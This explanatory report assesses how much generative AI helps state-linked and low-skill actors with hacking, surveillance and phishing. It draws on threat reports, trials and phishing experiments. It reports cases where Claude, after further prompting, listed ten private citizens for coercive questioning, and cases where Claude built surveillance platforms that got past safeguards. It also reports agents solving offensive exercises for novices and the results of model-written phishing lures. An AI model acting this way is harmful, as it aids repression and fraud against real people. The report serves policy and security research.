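# Generative AI in State-Linked Surveillance and Cyber Operations: The Evidence on Uplift for Low-Skill Actors

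## What uplift means and who the actors are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent text in many languages and working computer code. Intelligence services, the companies that work for them, criminal groups and individuals have used the models to study targets, draft deceptive messages and write malware, which is software that spies on, damages or takes over a computer. The companies that run the models look for such use, close the accounts behind it and publish some of what they find. Policymakers and security researchers want to know how much more harm people can do with the models than without them, a difference researchers call uplift.

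A closed account shows that somebody asked a model for help, but not whether the help made any difference. A fraudster who had a chatbot polish an email might otherwise have paid a translator, copied an old message, or sent the email with its mistakes and still found a victim. The company that closed the account rarely sees any of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for instance, describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose accounts the company disabled, and says the company could not independently verify anything that happened outside its platform.

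### The arithmetic of uplift

Uplift is what an actor achieves with AI minus the counterfactual baseline, which is what the same actor would have achieved with the best help otherwise available, such as a search engine, public code, a bought tool or a hired specialist. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use a similar definition: the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Others use the term more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists organisations whose definitions conflict. One is OpenAI, which rarely used the word and, when it did, meant a change between model versions rather than a change in what people could do. The word also implies an improvement, though some trials find none.

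In an invented example, a hundred people with no security training try to break into a deliberately vulnerable practice computer. With a search engine and free public tools, 10 succeed, taking six hours on average. Another hundred people have the same resources plus a chatbot, and 25 succeed, taking three hours on average. Uplift is 15 percentage points when measured as the difference in success rates, 2.5 as their ratio, or three hours as time saved.

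These measures can lead to different conclusions. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio because it has no units and allows comparison across tasks. But a rise from 1 success in a hundred to 3 gives a higher ratio than the example does, though it adds only two successful attackers per hundred. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute numbers by noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Time saved can also mislead, because it covers only the people who finish. In the example, the 25 who finished with the chatbot probably include some who would have failed without it, so the two groups of finishers are not alike.

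The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody succeeds unaided, because the baseline in the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone to do a task they could not do before. The flag can be misleading in a small trial, because even if none of 20 unaided people succeed, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

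Uplift depends on the baseline. If the same novices could buy an inexpensive ready-made attack kit, and 30 in a hundred would succeed with it, the chatbot's uplift relative to the kit would be minus 5 percentage points. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials, and who described comparison groups ranging from people with basic internet search to people with access to human experts. Choosing a baseline gets harder as AI spreads into ordinary software. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the baseline, because each new release can then look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing. One remedy is to fix the baseline to a date. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI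 set its threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparison with the tools available in 2021.

A usable claim about uplift has to specify the people, the task, the kind of AI access, what the comparison group had, and the size of the change with its margin of error. Few statements about real attackers come close to meeting this standard, but a trial by the research organisation RAND meets most of it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices gained 18 percentage points over people without AI on the easiest exercise, though the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

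### Three kinds of added capability

Reports of misuse tend to conflate three things a model can do. It can create a new capability, such as a method of attack nobody had used before. It can give an actor a capability that others already had. Or it can save labour on work the actor could already do.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the Russian-speaking developer capabilities that were unavailable from "multiple publicly available resources". This finding is essentially about whether the capabilities were new to the world, but people with access to public instructions may be unable to follow them. For example, researchers might publish a description of a software flaw with demonstration code. An experienced intruder can adapt the code in an afternoon, while a novice cannot get it to run, does not understand the error messages and gives up. A model that patiently explains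 each error adds no new attack method, but it may allow the novice to succeed. A model developer can therefore truthfully report "no novel capability" for a model that gives novices a great deal of uplift, and the amount of uplift has to be measured separately.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. The NCSC expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improvements to existing techniques, and expected the least skilled attackers to gain "significant uplift" in phishing and other deception.

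Saving an attacker labour can do as much damage as giving them new skill. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected yearly harm from an attack type using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. An attacker who makes four times as many attempts at the same success rate does four times the expected damage without having learned anything. They call this volume uplift, and distinguish it from efficacy uplift (a better chance per attempt) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims). Across nine modelled scenarios, they found that no single factor dominated and that uplift did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers. Their inputs were estimates by experts and by language models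 simulating experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

OpenAI also treats help with known methods as serious. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models at its "High" level, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and reserves the higher "Critical" level for models that could open unprecedented ones.

### The actors

State services have the staff, money and time to build or buy most of what they need. The contractors who work alongside them range from hackers for hire to companies that sell intrusion tools to governments. Criminal groups want money, and the larger ones divide labour much as a business does. Hacktivists attack for a political cause, usually with modest means. Lone novices, whom security professionals call script kiddies, depended until recently on code that more skilled people had prepared.

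State and criminal activity can overlap. A contractor may work for a ministry and also steal for its own profit, and investigators often infer government involvement from language, working hours and choice of victims. In this report, "state-linked" therefore covers anyone working for, paid by or apparently serving a government, and the strength of the evidence varies. OpenAI, for example, described one cluster of Korean-language accounts as consistent with what security researchers know of North Korean operators, but declined to attribute the accounts to North Korea.

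The size of uplift depends more on an actor's skill than on their affiliation. Murray and colleagues use a five-step scale of operations that runs from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Low-skill actors, those who could not carry out the task alone, are at the bottom of the scale, but their abilities vary. The RAND trial, which studied people below the level of expert attackers, separated novices from technical users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. A model can also help skilled people and beginners in different ways. Google's analysts, quoted in SiliconANGLE in January 2025, compared models to the standard software frameworks that skilled attackers already use, and described them as a learning and productivity tool for the less skilled.

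### The stages of an attack

An intrusion is a sequence of tasks, which security specialists call an attack chain. The intruder first picks a target and studies it (reconnaissance). The intruder often gets in by using a lure, a message meant to make someone click, reply, pay or hand over a password, and sometimes by exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. Once inside, the intruder runs malware, gains wider permissions and moves from machine to machine (lateral movement). Finally, the intruder steals data (exfiltration), encrypts it for ransom or commits sabotage.

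MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, divided this sequence into 14 tactics when Murray and colleagues used it in 2025. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides it into seven steps. Attackers do not always follow the order in either list, and they sometimes skip or repeat tactics.

Help with one task may add little to an attacker's chance of success, because an attack is a chain of steps. In Murray and colleagues' model, an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. If an attack has four independent steps, three with an 80 per cent chance of success and one with a 5 per cent chance, it works about 2.6 per cent of the time. Perfect help with all three easy steps raises that only to 5 per cent, whereas help that lifts the hard step to 50 per cent raises it to about 26 per cent. An actor's uplift therefore depends on whether the AI model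 is good at the step where that actor gets stuck, and a novice gets stuck at different steps from an intelligence service.

The NCSC's January 2024 forecast rated expected uplift by actor and by stage. On its scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" and below "significant uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
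|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deception, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

An improvement "from a low base" can be large as a ratio but small in absolute terms, so a beginner can improve several times over and remain a poor attacker. The NCSC based its two-year forecast on judgement rather than a trial, and the forecast period has now ended. Its successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, uses the same phrase for novices and still forecasts mainly better versions of existing methods rather than new ones.

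### Chatbots and agents

The early forecasts were mostly about chatbots, which answer in text. A chatbot's user has to decide what to ask, copy the answer into another program, run it, work out what went wrong and come back with a better question, and each step takes some skill. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read the results and choose what to do next, so its user may supply little more than a goal.

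In a trial by RAND researchers, people working with 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder exercises, even with eight hours to try. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, running models available in April 2026. It solved each in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

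Both the models and the way people used them changed between those tests, so the result does not isolate the effect of agents. The exercises also had no active defenders. Even so, the result changes what uplift measures. When people use a chatbot, the outcome depends on both the user and the model, whereas a novice using an agent may simply be passing on the model's own result. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials test the AI alone, as well as people with and without it.

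### The evidence and its beginnings

Four kinds of evidence bear on how much difference AI has made. In threat reports, AI developers and security companies describe misuse they have detected. These reports give the closest view of what real attackers ask for, but the publisher selects the cases. Counts of accounts pool many such cases. For example, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 banned accounts. Experiments provide the baseline that reports and counts lack by comparing people who have AI with people who do not, but they use volunteers and practice systems. Attack statistics record harm to real victims but do not separate AI's effect from other causes.

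Regular public reporting goes back to 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly described five state-affiliated groups whose accounts they had shut down. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) identified them by the company's own code names:

- Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar and sought help with basic scripts.
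- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on the country's weapons programme and drafted text that was probably for phishing them.
- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists, and asked for programming help.
- Charcoal Typhoon, affiliated with the Chinese state, used the models for scripts, translation and research into companies and security tools.
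- Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, put questions about intelligence agencies and public figures much as one would to a search engine. When it asked for code with apparent malicious intent, the model declined.

Microsoft concluded that the groups were treating AI as "another productivity tool", and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen a significant attack that relied on the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the models' contribution as "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI could already do. This description of uplift includes a baseline, which many later reports lack. But it was based on earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts, and the companies had not observed what the five groups would have done without a chatbot. All five were also established operations with trained staff, for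 whom help with scripts and translation does little more than save time, so the disclosures provide almost no evidence about novices.

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, not all of them engaged in hacking, and still found that attackers mostly fitted AI into their existing routines. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations.

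## Surveillance proposals, profiling and official reports written with chatbots

Officials and contractors have asked chatbots to write sales pitches for monitoring tools, look up a government's critics and polish reports to superiors. Much of the state-linked AI use that companies have disclosed is of this kind and involves no hacking. A competent clerk could do most of this work, so the uplift depends on whether a shortage of clerks was limiting the surveillance. OpenAI and Anthropic have described more than a dozen such cases since February 2025, most of them connected to China. In the more recent cases, the models also wrote software that security services used.

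### Pitches, proposals and searches

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts the company banned. Their users wrote in Chinese, worked mainland Chinese business hours and appeared to type their requests by hand. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably originated in China but did not name an organisation behind them.

Some of the users had ChatGPT write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, it collected posts from platforms like X, Facebook and Telegram, picked out conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies, and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany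 and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify the descriptions, and a vendor has reason to exaggerate who its customers are.

Another account in the group asked ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the product. This came closer to building surveillance than the pitches did, but the code mostly relied on a small model from Meta that anyone can download. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on its own models and could not tell whether anybody had deployed it. The group's other requests were largely office work. Users had ChatGPT translate screenshots, some announcing Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, and look up politicians and think tanks much as they might have with a search engine. One account had it write what seemed to be an end-of-year performance review, in which the employee claimed credit for writing phishing emails for clients in China.

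Eight months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described five more users, all apparently linked to Chinese government bodies or working on tools for them. One wanted promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", purportedly for a government client. The probe would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, who OpenAI thought was probably connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The proposed model would compare transport bookings with police records and alert the authorities when people in an undefined "high-risk" category travelled.

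OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT's answers to these two requests. The first user did not use ChatGPT for monitoring, and the second asked only for a general proposal, not for help building the system. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool, and in the Uyghur case it did not know what technology the user had in mind.

The remaining three users wanted information. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. These two users got almost no uplift compared with a search engine. The third asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. OpenAI judged that the use it had seen in China looked like individuals trying out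 a chatbot rather than agencies adopting one.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes another request of this kind, from a group of accounts whose vocabulary resembled that of China's police. The accounts mostly produced political cartoons and short comments for social media, but they also asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring public opinion online. The system would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, download videos for analysis and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

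Another group in the June report probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. Its members asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, and for comments insulting him. ChatGPT refused to write the insults.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI learned far more from one account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), the user mainly had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns to discredit, harass and silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

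In mid-October 2025 the user asked for something different: help in planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user already had a plan with six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi;
- attacking Takaichi's position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents;
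- stirring up complaints about the cost of living;
- accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings;
- encouraging anger at US tariffs, to draw attention away from Japan's relations with China;
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report broadly followed the earlier draft but left out Inner Mongolia. According to the user's text, the team had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

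OpenAI's investigators found a small number of posts with that hashtag on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, beginning in late October. The accounts posted it alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right ties and the effect of US tariffs on Japanese farming. In November, accounts posted the same memes with a slightly different hashtag in better Japanese. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI did not think they came from its models. The unusual hashtag and its timing match the user's report, which is good evidence that the campaign took place but does not show who planned the final version or what help they had.

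Hardly anyone saw the posts that OpenAI found. None of the YouTube videos had more than four views by late November, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and most of the tweets drew no response. OpenAI probably missed some of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

The status reports also described a much larger effort, with 300 people working on such operations in one province and equivalent teams elsewhere. The teams supposedly used more than 100 tactics, including filing mass complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended and posing as US immigration officials to frighten a critic. OpenAI could match some of these claims to public evidence. For example, the user described a false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with photographs of a gravestone, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in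 2023. Other claims concerned offline events that OpenAI could not check.

Officials have reason to overstate their success when writing to superiors, so their reports are weak evidence of impact. Writing such reports is, however, a common use of chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers internal reporting in a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Russian operators ran a sham think tank in Latin America. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

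The Takaichi case offers rare evidence of what an actor did after a model refused to help. The campaign was apparently under way about two weeks after the refusal, so the user's unit had either quickly found another way to finish the planning or never needed the help. In reports, the user mentioned trials of Chinese open-weight models, which a team can run on its own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this and had no evidence that such a model planned the campaign. The unit may have carried out the plan it already had. If so, ChatGPT's advice would have added little, and the refusal therefore did little to hinder the unit.

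The campaign failed, but the refusal may not be the reason, since the user's reports suggest that other campaigns did no better. In one update the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments.

OpenAI knows the user switched models only because the user returned to ChatGPT with the report. Otherwise, it could not have told whether the user had dropped the plan after the refusal or taken it to another model. The case therefore shows that an operation can continue after a refusal, but not how many do. The refusal also covered only part of the work, since ChatGPT would not help plan the harassment but did edit the same user's report.

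### From dossiers to working systems

In the OpenAI cases, ChatGPT mostly produced text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026, in which its model, Claude, did more than this. In most of the Chinese operations, Claude wrote documents and analysed material the users had collected, while in Iran and Mali it mainly wrote software.

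One operator in China used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement the Chinese state calls an "evil cult". Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages, then arranged the results under fixed headings, including one for leverage over the target. Anthropic believes the work served the party and state bodies that manage religious affairs.

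A separate user, probably a contractor for government clients, used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. Each briefing scored items by political sensitivity, and some recommended action that only a state could take. Anthropic considered the case notable because the work had become part of a bureaucratic routine, though it saw nothing new in the capabilities.

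Anthropic grouped three more users under "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and an internal manual on using AI for this work. The bureau also asked for the assembly point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Claude refused a police academy student's request for a weekly report, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic does not say whether the police acted on the list. The third user, a municipal cyber police unit, had something closer to a working system, which used the programming agent Claude Code to collect posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.

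The most hands-on Chinese case concerned Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. The operator had used other tools to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into profiles, noting who was short of money, disillusioned or separated from family. The operator then tried to recruit people who might have access to the Uyghur units, offering payment for information. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they came in. Claude declined several of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic reports no successful recruitment and has low confidence in its view that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator also had Claude draft tender documents and brochures for surveillance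 platforms, requests much like those OpenAI had described in 2025.

The Iranian operators used Claude to develop software. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units, which it linked with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units supplied data to a case-management system called Arman, where a person's file held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, used Claude to build a web interface for Arman. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts from the results.

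The other unit had Claude build tools to identify the people behind phone numbers and messaging accounts. Its main product was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested users' identities from social networks. A member of the unit used the extension on a large scale, so this system was certainly in operation. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to write surveillance software.

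In Mali, a single Claude subscriber built a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. Anthropic thinks this person was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service. Claude did most of the engineering, including designing and writing the software, but did not analyse the intercepted data. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards. It also generates an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that component. The finished platform runs on other models on the client's own premises, so closing the consultant's account stopped further development but did not shut the platform down.

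In June 2026, in its one case involving a commercial surveillance vendor, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It traced the work to an entity called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or to someone acting on its behalf. Claude sorted posts, about 25 at a time, by the writer's location, political leaning and membership of one of six groups, such as clergy, young people or the diaspora. The results went into Arabic briefings written in the style of a government report. The vendor had also prepared more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, but Anthropic does not think it had used them.

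The S2T case has some outside support. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure, found in leaked Colombian military files, that advertised similar capabilities. The brochure also covered later steps, including infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into devices. Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the vendor had taken those steps against real people. The brochure is also a partial baseline, since S2T was marketing such a product more than three years before Anthropic banned the account.

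### Whether cheaper paperwork widens surveillance

The Uyghur warning system would have needed booking data, access to police files and officers to act on its alerts, none of which a chatbot can provide. Writing a proposal to request money and permission is easier, and a Chinese security agency can surely find someone to do it, so a chatbot's help with that step adds little. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, took a similar view of the October 2025 cases. *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*, a CNN report by Lyngaas and Sciutto, quotes him as saying that the Communist Party had long watched its own population and now hoped AI would make it "a little bit better" at doing so.

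But the argument depends on data and enforcement being the scarce resources, and some states have plenty of both and may instead lack labour. A service that can copy messages from a hundred chat groups may not have enough people to read them. One with legal or practical power over phone companies may have no engineers to build a system that searches the records. The Malian consultant and the operator who knew no Arabic both count as low-skill actors for at least part of their task, because they apparently could not have done that part alone.

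Saving labour can also let an office work at a much larger scale, which Murray and colleagues call volume uplift. Suppose ten analysts each need half a day to research and write a dossier. In a month of 20 working days, they finish 400. If a model does the drafting and each dossier takes only 20 minutes of an analyst's time, they can finish 4,800. An office that once reserved its dossiers for prominent dissidents could start writing them about people who signed a petition.

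Anthropic's investigators see something like this happening. They report that a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, an Axios article (Sabin, 2026), quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that individual employees and contractors are automating work that used to take teams. Klein also said that AI had made surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

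The religious affairs unit would be the best available evidence of uplift if the figures were better supported. Anthropic does not explain how it learned the unit's former size, and it gives no earlier total to compare with the thousands of investigations. If the unit produced just as many before, the state has saved on salaries without putting more people under surveillance. The targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens, but without a list from before the unit adopted AI, readers cannot tell whether it investigated private citizens before then.

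More dossiers also do not automatically lead to more repression. Officers still have to summon, question or follow the ten citizens on the police student's list, and making reports easier to produce does not reduce the time that takes. China's police have the staff for at least some of this. The Syrian operation singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, but only China's domestic security services could use those relatives to put pressure on them. Easier analysis is therefore likely to do the most harm where a state already has the data and the officers but has had too few people to connect the two.

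The Malian case is the strongest evidence for a large effect, because one person did work that would normally occupy an engineering team, and the result covers almost everyone in the country with a phone. But the uplift depends on what the intelligence service would have done otherwise. It might have bought a platform from a foreign vendor, hired developers, or gone without. Anthropic does not estimate the cost or likelihood of any of these, so the size of the uplift remains unknown.

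### Which governments appear in the reports

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and their surveillance cases mostly concern rivals of the United States. This is partly because neither company offers its models in China, so users there break the rules just by logging in, usually through a service that hides their location. A government with permission to use the same models could ask for similar work without attracting an investigation.

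The companies also have political and commercial interests. OpenAI presented its October 2025 cases as part of an argument for "democratic AI" that it had already made to the White House. Two days after Anthropic published its September report, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, released an essay on the dangers of a Chinese lead in AI and called for continued limits on chip sales to China. These interests could affect which leads the companies pursue and which results they publish, though they don't make the cases untrue. Anthropic also describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones.

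There is little evidence on other governments. Mali is not a rival of the United States in the way China is, and the S2T platform was probably meant for customers in the Gulf. Anthropic linked one account with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, in a case it classed as an influence operation. The user had Claude profile journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and compile dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

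No US or European agency appears among Anthropic's surveillance cases. Such agencies may not use the models for surveillance, may do so with Anthropic's permission, or may do so in ways the company has not noticed or has not published. When CNN asked OpenAI whether it knew of US military or intelligence agencies using ChatGPT for hacking, the company did not answer directly and referred to its policy of using AI in support of democracy. The US military's Cyber Command has said openly that it will use AI tools in its missions. The number of published cases from each country is therefore no guide to which governments use AI most for surveillance.

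The Chinese government has rejected the accusations in general terms. Asked about OpenAI's October 2025 findings, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told CNN, "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China." Liu added that China was building its own system of AI governance, with laws on algorithms, generative AI and data security, and aimed to balance development with security. The quoted statement did not address the individual accounts. In September 2026, a few days after Anthropic published its cases, China's foreign ministry responded to a question about Amodei's essay, not about the surveillance. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press report, write that the ministry called for all parties to work together on AI.

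## Phishing lures and scam messages

Spies and fraudsters both rely on phishing, which means sending lures that pose as trustworthy messages. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC expected AI to help the least skilled attackers more with phishing than with any other part of an attack. Phishing is also relatively easy to study, because researchers can send harmless lures to volunteers or employees and count the clicks.

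### What a good lure takes

Writing a convincing lure once took a lot of skill and work. The writer had to be fluent in the target's language, because clumsy grammar makes people suspicious. They also needed local knowledge, such as how a Taiwanese academic addresses a stranger or what a New York lawyer's letter looks like. For spear phishing, which targets a particular person, they had to find out where that person worked and what they were busy with. This took time for each new target, so attackers mostly chose between sending a few careful messages and thousands of crude, identical ones.

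Language models write fluently in many languages at almost no cost. They imitate local manners fairly well, though they also invent details that a local would recognize as wrong. A model connected to a search engine can also research the targets, so an attacker can send tailored messages in bulk. A model does not supply a believable sender address, an audience or a way to collect the money.

Research is the slowest part of preparing a phishing lure. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) prepared lures for four people by hand, spending an average of 23 minutes researching each target and 10 minutes writing. Their automated tool did both for about four cents per email.

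### An experiment with 101 people

To test whether the phishing emails worked, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, randomly assigned them to four groups and sent each person one email. The participants expected "targeted marketing emails" and did not know the researchers were studying phishing or tracking clicks.

- The control group received an ordinary spam message, which the researchers had toned down until email programs let it through. In this group, 12 per cent clicked the link.
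- Human experts wrote to another group, offering students work as research assistants, and 54 per cent clicked.
- The AI tool researched, wrote and sent emails to a third group without human help, and 54 per cent clicked.
- The remaining group received emails from the same tool after the researchers had checked them and corrected some, and 56 per cent clicked.

Of the tool's profiles of the targets, 88 per cent were accurate and useful, 8 per cent described the right person but contained little of use, and 4 per cent described somebody else.

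The study appeared in a June 2026 journal volume, but the researchers probably sent the emails in autumn 2024. Sample emails in an earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), carry application deadlines in mid-November of that year. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o for research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

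With about 25 people in each group, the click rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. In the expert group, 13 of 24 people clicked, so the true rate could be between about 35 and 72 per cent. The range for the unaided tool is almost the same, so the true rate for either one could be more than 20 points higher than for the other. The gap between each of them and the control group is too large to be chance.

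A formatting error makes the comparison with experts weaker still. It changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72 per cent of those recipients clicked, compared with 38 per cent (5 of 13) of the others. The numbers are so small that the difference could be luck, but if the error attracted clicks, the experts' intended email would have had a lower click rate than the headline figure. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, whereas the tool tailored each message, so experts who spent half an hour on every target might have done better.

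No group received lures written by unaided novices, so the experiment cannot measure how much AI helps a beginner. The control group comes closest, because anyone can copy a spam message, and the 42-point difference suggests that the possible gain is large. But the people running the AI tool were not beginners. Heiding and colleagues used persuasion research to write its instructions and put the development time at about 260 hours. A novice in late 2026 could probably have a programming agent build much of such a tool, which nobody could have relied on in 2024.

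### Tests on employees and older people

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test, on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The researchers used small open-weight models on their own hardware to read public web pages about each target, summarise them and write a tailored email. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing each. Other staff received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password-reset message based on the university's earlier training exercises. The university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming.

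For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent one to three model-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers in California. A Reuters journalist helped recruit and interview the volunteers. An earlier experiment led by Heiding, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using expert rules.

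| Test | Recipients | Clicked on model-written lures | Clicked on human-written lures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 volunteers | 30–44% | 69–79% (expert rules); 19–28% (generic) |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 university volunteers | 54% (tailored, no human help) | 54% (expert); 12% (adapted spam) |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | 11% clicked at least once | None sent |
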